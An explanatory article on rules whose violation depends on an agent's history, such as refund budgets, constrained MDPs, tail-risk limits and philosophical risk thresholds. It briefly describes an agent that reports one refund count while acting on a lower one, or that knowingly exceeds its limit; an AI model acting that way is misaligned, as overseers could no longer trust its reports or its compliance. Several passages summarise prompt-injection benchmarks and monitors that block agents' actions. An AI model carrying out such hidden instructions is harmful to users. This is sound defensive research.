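# Budgeted, cumulative and history-dependent prohibitions in agent behavior

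## What makes a rule depend on the past

A rule is history-dependent if whether an act breaks it depends on what happened before the act. Many ordinary rules are like this. A lorry driver may drive only so many hours in a day, a bank card has a monthly limit, and a surgeon may not operate until the patient has consented. Someone who sees only one hour of driving or one card payment cannot tell whether it broke the rule. The same is true of software agents, programs that choose one action after another to carry out a task. This has become a practical concern now that companies let agents built on language models send email, move money and delete files. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take, and from the study of automata in computer science. Philosophers have studied a related question about small risks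 that add up.

### One request, two histories

A company might use a language model agent to handle complaints about goods that broke or never arrived. The agent can issue refunds through a tool call, a structured request that lets the model act on the world. The company wants it to check proof of purchase and delivery before paying. Because that check sometimes fails for innocent reasons, such as a lost receipt, the agent may issue at most two unverified refunds per shift, meaning refunds it pays without completing the check.

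Suppose a rule allows an agent to issue at most two unverified refunds per shift. At three o'clock on Monday, a customer asks for $40 back for a lamp that never arrived, and the courier's tracking page is down. The agent has issued one unverified refund that shift, so the rule permits this one. At three o'clock on Tuesday, the agent receives the same request in the same circumstances, but it has already issued two unverified refunds that shift, so the rule forbids a third.

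Any check that reads only the current request (the amount, the item, the customer's words, the state of the tracking page) receives the same input on both days, so it gives the same answer. If it allows the refund, it is wrong on Tuesday, and if it blocks the refund, it is wrong on Monday. A more sophisticated check of the same request would do no better, because the information that distinguishes the two days is in the history, the ordered sequence of observations and actions up to that moment. Blocking every unverified refund would keep the agent within its limit, but that rule is stricter than the one the company wrote.

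In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor, which is software outside the model that reads an agent's actions and, in live use, can block one before it takes effect. Their rules had the form "money may move only after an approval". Many of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and web pages to steer an agent off its task. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the condition was never met and the rules flagged every risky type of action, as a check of the current call alone would. They fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%, because legitimate banking also involves moving money.

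### Kinds of history-dependent rule

Rules depend on different parts of the past, so they require the agent, or the software around it, to remember different things.

| Kind of rule | Example | What someone has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Count | At most two unverified refunds per shift | The number so far |
| Running total | At most $500 in refunds per day without a manager | The sum so far |
| Rate in a moving window | At most three adjustments of a heating valve in any six hours | The times of the last three adjustments |
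| Once-only permission | A manager's approval covers one refund above $200 and then lapses | Whether the approval is still unused |
| Order of steps | No deletion of a customer's record before that customer has confirmed it | Which customers have confirmed |
| Duty triggered by an earlier act | After an unverified refund, send the fraud team a note before the shift ends | Which notes are outstanding |

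A count is a running total in which every act has a weight of one. A moving window differs from both because the agent regains allowance as old acts drop out of the window. The triggered duty is the only kind of rule in the table that an agent can break by doing nothing. Some triggered duties arise from the breach of another rule, which raises logical difficulties of its own.

Ordering rules often leave unclear what the earlier step has to match. In one record that Kekatos and colleagues describe, an agent searched a database, read an entry, asked for confirmation of a deletion and then carried it out. The run satisfied their basic rule because an approval came before the deletion. But the rule requires only some approval earlier in the same run, so approval to delete one file would cover the deletion of another, and approval from last month would still count. A stricter version ties the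 approval to the particular object and sets a time limit, such as consent within the past 24 hours.

### From a whole history to one number

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward, and moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A policy, in this technical sense, maps what the agent knows to an action or to probabilities over actions. To express a limit, one assigns each action a non-negative cost, here 1 for an unverified refund and 0 for everything else. The budget is the largest total cost the rule allows over a stated period, here 2 per shift. The standard constrained MDP keeps only the expected (average) total cost within the budget, while the refund rule is stricter because it must hold on every shift.

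For limits of that firmer kind, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* that a policy which sees only the current state can do worse than the best safe policy. Their counterexample has one state, two actions and a budget of Δ units. Going left earns a reward, uses one unit of the budget and leads back to the same state, while going right ends the episode. The best plan is to go left Δ times and then right. A policy that sees only the state must use the same probabilities at every visit. If it goes left with probability *q* above zero, the chance of Δ + 1 lefts in a row is *q* raised to the power Δ + 1, which is also above zero, so the policy cannot guarantee the limit. The only safe policy of this type goes right at once and earns the least.

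In the refund case, an agent without memory might grant each unverified request with a probability of one in ten. On a shift with three such requests, it would break the rule one time in a thousand. It would also grant only 0.3 unverified refunds on average, although the company would accept two.

Reading the entire history would solve the problem at a heavy price. If a shift brings 50 requests and each ends in a refusal, a verified refund or an unverified one, there are 3⁵⁰ possible histories, about 7 × 10²³. Castellano and colleagues replace all that with the remaining budget *K*:

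*K*₀ = Δ, and *K*ₜ₊₁ = *K*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁,

where *D* is 1 if the latest step incurred a cost and 0 if it did not. The pair (*s*, *K*) is an augmented state, the ordinary state together with a record of the past. A limit on a whole run now becomes a condition on single steps: never incur a cost when *K* is 0. Castellano and colleagues show that a policy which sees only this pair can do as well as any policy that complies by reading the full history. For the refund agent *K* takes three values, 2, 1 and 0. On Monday afternoon it stands at 1 and on Tuesday at 0, and that difference is all the rule needs.

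A summary of the past is enough for a rule if any two histories with the same summary and current state get the same verdicts on everything that could follow. The refund agent can forget who received the earlier refunds, how large they were and when it paid them. If the company added "and never two to the same customer", the agent would need a list of names instead of one number. A finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one by one, is one way to write such a summary exactly.

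### What the wording leaves open

The remaining budget is unclear unless the rule specifies what it counts. Suppose an agent may make two refunds per shift without verification, and the log, the record of tool calls and results that the surrounding software keeps, shows three unverified refund calls in one shift. The first, for a kettle, timed out. The second repeated it a minute later and succeeded. The third refunded two orders for another customer. That makes three calls, two successful calls, three refunded orders and two customers. The agent stayed within its limit if the rule counts successful calls or customers, but exceeded it if the rule counts all calls or refunded orders.

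The right reading depends on the rule's purpose. If the company wants to limit its losses, a failed attempt should not count, because it costs nothing, and two orders should count twice as much as one. If the company wants to limit how readily the agent skips a check, the failed attempt should count. Time-outs are hard to count under either reading, because a missing reply does not show whether the money left the account. The first call to buy the kettle may have gone through, in which case the retry paid a second time.

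A customer may also send the receipt an hour after the agent paid the refund. If the company then counts the refund as verified, the budget can go back up, whereas the *K* of Castellano and colleagues only stays level or falls.

A limit per shift also requires a definition of when a shift ends. It may end at a set time, at a handover, or when someone restarts the software. If a restart counts, the agent may issue two more unverified refunds after every crash. Even with a clear boundary, if shifts change at five o'clock, the agent may issue two unverified refunds at 4:55 and two more at 5:05. A limit of two in any eight hours would prevent this, but it requires the time of each refund, and Kekatos and colleagues found that the benchmark records they studied never include timestamps.

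It can also be unclear whose acts count toward the limit. If two copies of the agent work the same shift alongside human staff who can also issue refunds, "at most two per shift" could mean two refunds each or two altogether.

### Limits on single acts do not add up

A strict rule for each refund would avoid this bookkeeping, but it wouldn't limit the total refunded. For example, since the company is presumably worried about fraud, a designer could have the agent pay without verification when the chance of fraud is below 5% and refuse otherwise. The agent could apply that rule by checking only the current request, regardless of how much it had already refunded.

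Philosophers face the same problem with moral theories that contain absolute prohibitions, such as the rule that one must never kill an innocent person, however much good would come of it. These theories need to say when an act that only might kill an innocent person is forbidden. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive a car, but if only certainty is enough, the prohibition almost never applies. *Absolutist AI* (2023) raises the same difficulty for AI systems that follow absolute duties. The natural compromise is to forbid an act when the probability of a violation is above a threshold *t*. Critics ask why the threshold should be 5% and not 4%. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, answers that in the simplest cases it is set at one half by a modest principle of rational choice, which rejects an option if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level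 of value and a better chance of reaching some.

But another objection applies wherever the line falls. It comes from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets it out as follows. Two skiers are going down a slope, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots that skier first. The theory permits killing a deliberate attacker and absolutely forbids killing a person who is a threat by accident. For each skier there is an independent probability *p* of innocence, and *p* is just below *t*. So shooting the first skier is permissible, and so is shooting the second. The chance that at least one of them is innocent, however, is

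1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*²,

which can exceed *t*. With *t* at 5% and *p* at 4%, it is 7.84%. Each act passes and the pair fails. The arithmetic carries over to refunds: after twenty independent payments with a 4% chance of fraud each, the chance that at least one went to a fraudster is about 56%.

If we judge the shots one at a time and ignore the pair, the marksman may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that passes through both. Firing the single bullet is one act with a risk of 7.84%, which the threshold forbids. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets makes this difference, just as it would be odd if the agent could refund two doubtful orders in two calls but not in a batch.

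In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) states the principle that if doing A is appropriate whether or not one does B, and doing B is appropriate whether or not one does A, then doing both is appropriate. He notes that a version of the argument dates from 1983. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases such as a bomb that is safe if one cuts either wire but explodes if one cuts both, because each cut is appropriate only if one leaves the other wire alone.

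That condition suggests the reply closest to a budget, which is to apply the threshold to sequences of acts. The first shot then uses up some of the permitted risk, making the second impermissible. Huemer thinks this fails for large numbers. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of *t*. If *t* is 5%, the chance of at least one wrongful conviction passes *t* after about 1,026 trials, and a large country holds far more than that. He also asks whose acts count towards the total. If every jury's convictions count, the standard of proof approaches certainty as the number of trials grows. If only a jury's own convictions count, one jury may convict at 95% confidence while another, having already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence, needs 99%. *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016), which discusses repeated gambles with lives, likewise rejects as too severe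 a fixed budget of sacrifices that forbids any more once it is used up.

These objections are serious for a moral theory but much weaker against a company's rule. Huemer's courts face a problem because an absolute prohibition never expires and has no natural boundary around the people it covers. A company can specify when its rule expires and whom it covers, and "per shift" already sets the time limit.

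Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue instead that if the prohibition rests on what each individual can object to, the threshold should apply to the risk that each person bears. Neither skier faces more than *p*, so both shots are permissible and so is the pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a rejoinder from Huemer and from Jackson and Smith (2016), in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, that the puzzle returns when two risks fall on the same person. Huemer adds a case in which the limit per person is 10%. A soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, but may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because no resident faces a risk above 10%. A limit of one unverified refund per customer similarly allows any number of refunds,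 as long as each goes to a different customer.

Tarsney accepts the consequence that Jackson and Smith find absurd. On the view Tarsney calls Minimalism, the risk threshold applies only to single choices, and a series of permissible choices is permissible. The marksman with one bullet still makes two choices, one about each skier, and carries them out with one movement. But if the marksman can only shoot both or neither, there is a single choice, and Minimalism forbids shooting, although it would permit the same two deaths if separate shots were possible. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive but argues that an absolutist can avoid it only by accepting something at least as implausible. Tarsney points out that one alternative would let one person take a risk that another may not, merely because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". That does sound strange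 as a claim about morality, but it is exactly what the company intended for the refund agent on Monday and Tuesday.

Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a theory that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities cannot give a verdict in every case while also permitting some risky acts, forbidding some acts that are not certain violations, and treating morally equivalent acts alike. Permitted risks can add up until the series of acts has the same prospects as a single forbidden act. Theories that rank duties above good results can avoid this conflict. One version lets good results decide only between acts that are equally right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implausibly fanatical, since the slightest extra risk of wrongdoing then outweighs any benefit. A milder version caps the value of good results. If saving lives can never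 be worth more than 100 units and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, saving enough lives can justify up to a 10% risk of killing an innocent person.

Huemer prefers to give up absolute prohibitions and weigh each possible violation by its probability. Expected violations add up, so two acts at 0.04 each count the same as one act at 0.08. *Absolutist AI* proposes to keep the probabilities but round small expected violations down to zero, so that ordinary benefits can justify a slight risk. The verdict then depends again on how one divides the acts. If everything below 0.05 rounds to zero, two separate acts at 0.04 each count as zero, while one act at 0.08 still counts.

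### Three counts

So far the number of earlier refunds has been a given, but for a working agent it can mean three different things. The recorded count is the number of relevant acts in the log. The acted-on count is the number consistent with the agent's behavior, whatever the agent says. The reported count is the number the agent states when asked or in its final report.

An agent can report one count and, within a minute, act as if it were lower. Suppose the log contains two unverified refunds. Asked how many it has issued, the agent answers two. Then another customer writes in and the agent issues a refund without verification, which would be allowed only if the count were zero or one.

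Such gaps can have several ordinary causes. Compaction, which replaces the full history of a long conversation with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue, may have dropped the first refund. The agent may treat a retry as the same refund while the log lists it as another. A language model also answers a question and decides on a request in separate outputs, which may not draw on the same number. The recorded count can also be wrong, because it misses a refund that a colleague paid by hand and may list a timed-out call as a failure when the money went out.

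The count the agent acts on is the hardest to establish, because its behavior usually indicates only a range. Granting a refund suggests that the agent counted fewer than two earlier ones, and refusing suggests that it counted two or more, unless it refused because it distrusted the customer. An agent that knowingly exceeds its limit also behaves, on that request, exactly like one that has lost count.

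## Limits that hold on average

The constrained MDP limits cost only on average, and it has exact solutions. According to *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), most methods for training agents under a budget use constrained MDPs.

### The problem and its linear program

Let an agent make *H* decisions in a run, each with a reward *r* and a cost *c*. The constrained MDP asks for the policy that

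maximizes E[*r*₁ + … + *r*_H] subject to E[*c*₁ + … + *c*_H] ≤ *d*,

where E is the average over chance events and over any random choices the policy makes, and *d* is the budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

One can solve an ordinary MDP backwards by finding the best last action for every state, then the best action before that, and so on to the start. This works because the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there or on what it would have done elsewhere. With a budget on the average, the best action does depend on what the agent would do in other states, because using budget in one state leaves less for the others. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) describes the standard alternative, which finds the actions for all states at once, and credits it to Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

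The unknowns are the probabilities *q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) that at step *h* the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. Together they make up the policy's occupancy measure. Expected reward is the sum of *q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) times the reward of each pair, and expected cost is the same sum with costs. The probabilities cannot be negative, and at the first step they must match the known starting state. After that, the chance of being in a state must equal the chance of arriving there:

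Σₐ *q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ *p*(*s* | *s′*, *a′*) *q*ₕ₋₁(*s′*, *a′*).

These conditions are all linear in *q*, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Under the resulting policy, the agent in state *s* takes action *a* with probability *q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) / Σ_b *q*ₕ(*s*, *b*). *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) uses the same program for runs without a fixed end, where later steps count for less.

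In a one-step example, action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.4. The program maximizes *q*(A) subject to *q*(A) ≤ 0.4 and *q*(A) + *q*(B) = 1, so the best policy takes A with probability 0.4. The only deterministic policy within the budget is to always take B, which gives no reward. A constrained MDP may therefore have no deterministic optimal policy, although an ordinary MDP always has one.

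The amount of randomness can be small. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proved that with *M* limits there is an optimal policy in which randomizing adds at most *M* actions. With one budget, the policy therefore needs only one random choice between two actions. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on this theory, notes that randomizing is still hard to defend in practice because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. Two customers with the same missing lamp could get different answers because of a random number. However, the best policy without randomness can be far worse, and even checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large cases.

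### A price on violations

The linear program has an unknown for every step, state and action, which is too many for large problems. Many practical algorithms use a Lagrangian method instead. They charge the agent a price λ, the multiplier, for each unit of cost, and the agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost. That is an ordinary MDP. After each round the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*C* − *d*)),

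where *C* is the expected cost of the current policy and η is a small step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls when the agent has room to spare.

In the one-step case, with a penalty of λ for taking A, A is worth 1 − λ and B is worth 0. The agent always takes A if λ is below 1 and always takes B if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 it is indifferent, so every mixture is equally good, including A every time, and the penalty does not determine which mixture it uses. A penalty of 1 is still correct in one sense. If the agent takes A with probability *p*, the penalized objective is *p* − λ(*p* − 0.4). Its highest value is 1 − 0.6λ for λ up to 1 and 0.4λ for λ above 1. This maximum is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.4, the reward of the best policy within the budget. This agreement, known as strong duality, holds for constrained MDPs in general.

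*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even on average, but only playing all three equally often keeps the opponent from gaining by changing strategy. Similarly, the update leaves the price at 1 only when the mixture is 0.4.

With a step size of 0.1 and a starting price of 0, the agent takes A for the first 17 rounds, and the price rises by 0.06 each time to reach 1.02. The agent then switches to B, which lowers the price by 0.04 to 0.98 and makes A best again. After that, the price stays close to 1 and the agent takes A in about two rounds out of five. This average meets the limit, but in almost every round the agent follows a policy that either breaks the limit or earns nothing.

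Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum of errors, in which a round below budget cancels a round above it, for their two Lagrangian algorithms. They bounded the sum of the overshoots alone, which is a stronger guarantee, for their two algorithms based on linear programs. In the example, the signed sum climbs to about 10 over the first 17 rounds and then stays near that level, while the sum of the overshoots grows by 0.6 every time the agent takes A. Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead improves the policy in steps, using the latest policy as the baseline for the next step.

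### The same average on very different shifts

Now let ten customers ask for an unverified refund during a shift, and count one unit of reward and one of cost for each refund the agent grants. The average limit is two. Here are three policies:

| Policy | Average refunds per shift | Shifts with more than two | Average on the worst 10% of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant all ten with probability 0.2, otherwise none | 2 | 20% | 10 |
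| Grant each request with probability 0.2 | 2 | 32% | 4.4 |
| Grant the first two and refuse the rest | 2 | 0% | 2 |

All three earn the same reward and meet the limit exactly, so they are equally good solutions to the constrained MDP. But on one shift in five, the first issues eight more refunds than "at most two" allows.

The first two policies even have the same occupancy measure (the chance of each action at each step), since each request has a 20% chance of approval under both. The measure doesn't show whether those actions tend to happen together. A designer who solved the linear program and got these probabilities would end up with the second policy, which breaks the rule on nearly a third of shifts.

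An average limit of two refunds per shift allows at most two shifts in three to exceed two refunds, because each breach takes at least three. This maximum occurs when two shifts have three refunds each and the third has none.

An average limit is still the right one when losses add up across runs and the same party bears all of them. If the company cares only about its yearly loss to fraud and each unverified refund carries the same expected loss, ten refunds on one shift and none on the next four are as bad as two on each of the five. The total also stays close to the average over many shifts. Over 1,000 independent shifts, the all-or-nothing policy would grant 2,000 refunds on average, with a standard deviation of about 126, so the yearly total would seldom be more than an eighth over budget. The case for an average limit is weaker if a single bad shift can do lasting damage, such as when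 ten payments in one evening attract a fraud ring. It fails if the harm falls on different people, since preventing harm to one patient doesn't compensate another who was harmed.

### A plan the agent would not choose midway

An average limit also makes the right action depend on things that did not happen. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, and two scores, a reward and a second measure whose average must not fall below zero. Only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 on both scores. An agent that starts on the left can stay and get 0 on both, or move right and get a reward of 1 but −1 on the second measure. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, it may move from there with probability at most 0.25, since 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0. If it is certain to start on the left, it must always stay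 there. So even when the agent knows it is on the left, the right action depends on how likely it was to start on the right.

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that when a limit holds only on average, the best plan at the start can stop being the best one later. In his example, the average share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. With probability ½, the process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise the agent reaches a state *y* and chooses between action *a*, which pays $10 a step, and action *b*, which pays $20 a step but spends 10% of the time in bad states. A plan that uses *b* has an expected share of ½(20% + 10%) = 15%, which is over the limit, so the plan must use *a*. An agent that began at *y* would choose *b*, because 10% is within the limit and *b* pays twice as much.

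The refund agent could face the same conflict. Suppose the limit is an average of two unverified refunds per shift, and on half of all shifts an outage forces the agent to pay three. On the other shifts it may then grant only one, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. But an agent that read the limit afresh on a shift without an outage would grant two.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the original plan is still optimal at *y* if one adjusts the limit. The unlucky branch uses up some of the allowance, leaving a limit of 5% at *y*, which only *a* meets. They doubt this would satisfy Haviv, since the agent at *y* already knows it avoided the unlucky branch.

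The paper's lottery example shows that the adjustment can also loosen a limit absurdly. A person wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 30%. Without a win, the person cannot afford a yacht. But if the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the optimal plan is to squander the money after a win, because a win is so rare that its consequences barely affect the average. An agent with an average limit could likewise approve everything on one shift in a hundred and use little of its budget.

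Haviv's remedy is to require the limit to hold with probability one on every path the process might take. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had compared such limits with average ones and found the two equivalent for some classes of MDP but different for many others. The stricter form stops the lottery winner from squandering. But in Haviv's own example it leaves no permissible policy, because the process ends up at 20% half the time, whatever the agent does.

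Chong and colleagues therefore propose to limit only what the agent's decisions can affect. The calculation then excludes the unlucky branch, and *b* is right both at the start and at *y*. For refunds, this means not counting payments that an outage forced on the agent. That suits a company that wants to restrain the agent's own choices, but a company that wants to cap its losses should count the outage refunds, which makes the stricter limit on other days sensible.

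Another option is to carry the adjusted limit forward. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) add a threshold to the state, and the plan assigns a new threshold to each possible next state. For an average limit, the current cost plus the average of the next thresholds must not exceed the current threshold. In the outage example, the agent starts with a threshold of 2, which becomes 3 if there is an outage and 1 otherwise. Its limit on an ordinary shift is therefore 1, so it has no reason to change its plan. This keeps the agent to its plan but does not answer Haviv's complaint, because the threshold still depends on an outage that did not occur. An agent restarted during the shift also needs the current threshold, because the original limit of 2 would let it grant too much on an ordinary shift.

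### Limits on the worst runs

A limit on the average cost of the worst runs falls between a limit on the average over all runs and a limit on each run. The usual reason for using one, given in *SteinGate* (2026), is that many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophe under a limit on the overall average. The most common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in a fixed share of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) seeks the policy with the highest reward whose CVaR stays within a budget. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, using the worst 10% of runs to find policies that meet the budget on average but exceed it in the tail.

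The last column of the refund table gives this measure. A limit of five would exclude the all-or-nothing policy, at 10, and allow the policy that decides each request separately, at 4.4, even though the separate-decision policy breaks "at most two" more often. Tail limits depend on the size of a breach as well as its frequency. A limit of two on the worst 10% is much stricter than a limit of two on the overall average, but it still allows three refunds on one shift in fifteen if the agent grants none on the others. It is also harder to check, because only ten of every hundred test runs count towards the result.

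Limits of this kind do not remove the problem of changing plans. Chow and Pavone show that a plan can fail a tail limit at the start but pass it after every possible first step. Suppose an agent may average at most two refunds per shift over the worst half of its shifts. On busy days it grants four refunds with probability ¼ and otherwise none, so the worst half averages two. On quiet days it always grants two, so it passes on either kind of day. But if both kinds are equally likely, the worst half of all shifts averages 2.5, so the plan fails when it is judged before the kind of day is known.

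More strangely, a cap on variance can rule out a plan that never costs more than the one it allows. In another of their examples, the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One plan then adds 10 either way, for a total of 10 or 20. The other adds 20 if the first step cost 0 and 10 if it cost 10, for a total of 20 every time. The first plan's variance is 25, so any cap below that rules it out and allows the second, which has no variance.

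*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian et al., 2026) applies tail limits to language-model agents. Before each step, the software samples several possible outcomes of the proposed action and scores the risk of each with fixed rules and a language model. It averages the worst scores, giving more weight to higher ones, and compares the result with what remains of a budget for the whole task. If the result is too high, the software rejects the action and tries others, for example up to three times. If none passes, it ends the task with a safe reply.

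To test the tail measure, they replaced it with a plain average. The success rate of attacks through the user's prompt rose from 40.35% to 71.75% with GPT-4o and from 48.40% to 77.75% with GPT-5.2. These gaps probably overstate the benefit of looking at the tail, because the plain-average version did worse than no defense, where the rates were 55.50% and 69.80% respectively. Missing some rare dangers would not explain that result. Their check also differs from a CVaR limit on whole runs, since it applies the tail measure to the next step and adds up the scores of earlier steps.

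### Averages over different kinds of act

An average can also hide violations that are common in one kind of act and absent from the rest. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied this in the individual fields of tool calls, such as an email's recipient, body and any attachment. Text from a web page may properly influence the body but should never set the recipient. They count a violation when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the software lets the change through.

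Researchers replayed recorded attacks on agents under a limit that allowed violations in up to 10% of all fields. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in what an agent reads, only 2.9% of all fields were violations with GPT-4o-mini. But the software let through every attacked target field, the kind that holds a recipient or an account number. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 10.5% of target fields were violations, compared with none when target fields had their own limit.

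If one kind of field makes up a share *p* of all fields, an overall limit of α allows a violation rate of up to α/*p* within that kind. Target fields made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of them. To guarantee 1% for target fields through the overall limit alone, a company would have to lower it to 0.12%, which would block many harmless calls. Similarly, if refunds above $500 make up 2% of all refunds, a company that leaves at most 2% of its refunds unverified could leave every one of those unverified.

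Rahman and colleagues instead set a separate limit for each kind of field. Their software scores how closely a field's value resembles untrusted text compared with the user's request, and blocks values above a cutoff. For each kind, they choose the loosest cutoff that keeps (*v* + 1)/(*n* + 1) within the limit, where *n* is the number of labeled examples and *v* is the number of violations the cutoff would let through. In replays across six models, no attacks succeeded, compared with 6.0% under a single overall limit and 39.7% with no defense. But the agents completed only 25.2% of tasks when the software replaced blocked values with trusted ones, compared with 35.0% under the overall limit. When the software rejected the call instead, they completed 9.9%, compared with 27.4% under the overall limit.

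Separate limits also need enough examples of each kind. With *n* examples, the formula cannot give a value below 1/(*n* + 1) even if there are no violations, so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. Each model had only 0 to 22 examples of fields that hold passwords and other credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled these fields with target and command fields under one limit, and they saw no credential violations in their tests. The guarantee covers only the pooled average, so the violation rate for credentials could still exceed 1% while the pool's rate stayed below it.

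## Limits that hold on every run

If a limit must hold on every shift, what happened or might have happened on other shifts no longer matters. The agent needs to know only its current state and remaining budget, so a planner can again work backwards from the last action, as in an ordinary MDP.

### Planning with the remaining budget

Let *V*ₕ(*s*, *K*) be the most reward the agent can expect from step *h* onwards when it is in state *s* with remaining budget *K*. Then

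*V*ₕ(*s*, *K*) = maxₐ [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + Σₛ′ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*ₕ₊₁(*s′*, *K* − *c*(*s*, *a*)) ],

where the maximum covers only actions that still let the agent keep the limit. This is an ordinary MDP with more states and no separate constraint, so any standard method can solve it. The agent does not need to randomize either. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for every randomized policy that keeps such a limit, a deterministic one earns at least as much and costs no more.

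Many learning algorithms discount costs, so that a cost after *t* steps counts for only γᵗ of its size, with γ slightly below 1. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, track the budget for such a total with a scaled update:

*z*₀ = *d*, and *z*ₜ₊₁ = (*z*ₜ − *l*ₜ) / γ,

where *d* is the budget and *l*ₜ is the cost at step *t*. The division converts what remains into the units of the next step, so the update never has to refer to the time. With γ = 1 it becomes the plain update, remaining budget minus cost.

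Discounting changes the rule, however. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 2, an agent that pays unverified refunds on the first two requests has *z* = 0.12 left. Each refusal then raises *z* by a ninth, and after 20 refusals it exceeds 1, so the agent may pay a third unverified refund. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 in all their experiments.

To enforce the limit, Sootla and colleagues impose an infinite penalty whenever *z* is below zero. Any policy with a finite expected total then keeps the limit with probability one. Learning algorithms cannot work with infinity, so in practice the penalty is a finite number, such as 200, and a large reward can again outweigh a small risk of incurring it. On a simulated double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but some reappeared at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000. They attribute this to numerical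 problems, since the ordinary costs lay between 0 and 1.

On a pendulum task, three standard algorithms with this change stayed within the limit on every test run, while versions built to meet the limit on average exceeded it on some runs. On a harder navigation task, a few runs still went over. Even a policy that stays within the limit on 100 independent test runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 3%.

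### Keeping enough for what follows

Whether an agent may take an action depends on how much of its budget the action could lead it to use later, as well as how much the action uses immediately. Suppose the agent can accept a claim for a parcel of two items and must then refund each item that turns out to be missing, with or without verification. Accepting the claim uses none of the agent's allowance of unverified refunds, but it can lead to two of them. If the agent has only one left, it must not accept the claim.

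Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest remaining budget that makes each action safe:

*k*\*(*s*, *a*) = maxₛ′ [ *D*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + minₐ′ *k*\*(*s′*, *a′*) ],

where *s′* ranges over every state that could follow, and *D* is 1 if the step could incur a cost and 0 if not. The maximum assumes the worst luck and the minimum assumes the most careful choices afterwards. The agent may take an action only if *K* is at least *k*\*, which is 2 for the parcel. Their algorithm starts with zero everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. It has to start low, because adding one to every value of a solution gives another solution that is too strict.

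The formula depends only on whether an outcome is possible, so a one-in-a-million chance that the second item is missing rules out the claim just as a 50% chance would. Sootla and colleagues accept that such a limit is too restrictive for some applications.

For ordinary refund requests, the agent can always refuse at no cost, so it is enough never to pay when *K* is 0.

### One refund and three requests

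Suppose an agent may grant only one more unverified refund, and three more customers will ask for one before the shift ends. Granting a request is worth 10 to the company with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise. The agent learns each request's value when it arrives and must answer at once.

On the last request, the agent has no reason to hold back. It pays whatever the value, so before the request arrives the remaining refund is worth

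0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4.

With two requests to come, paying a low-value one earns 2, while refusing it keeps a refund worth 4.4. The agent therefore refuses it, so the refund is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.4 = 6.08. With three to come, the same reasoning gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6.08 = 7.256.

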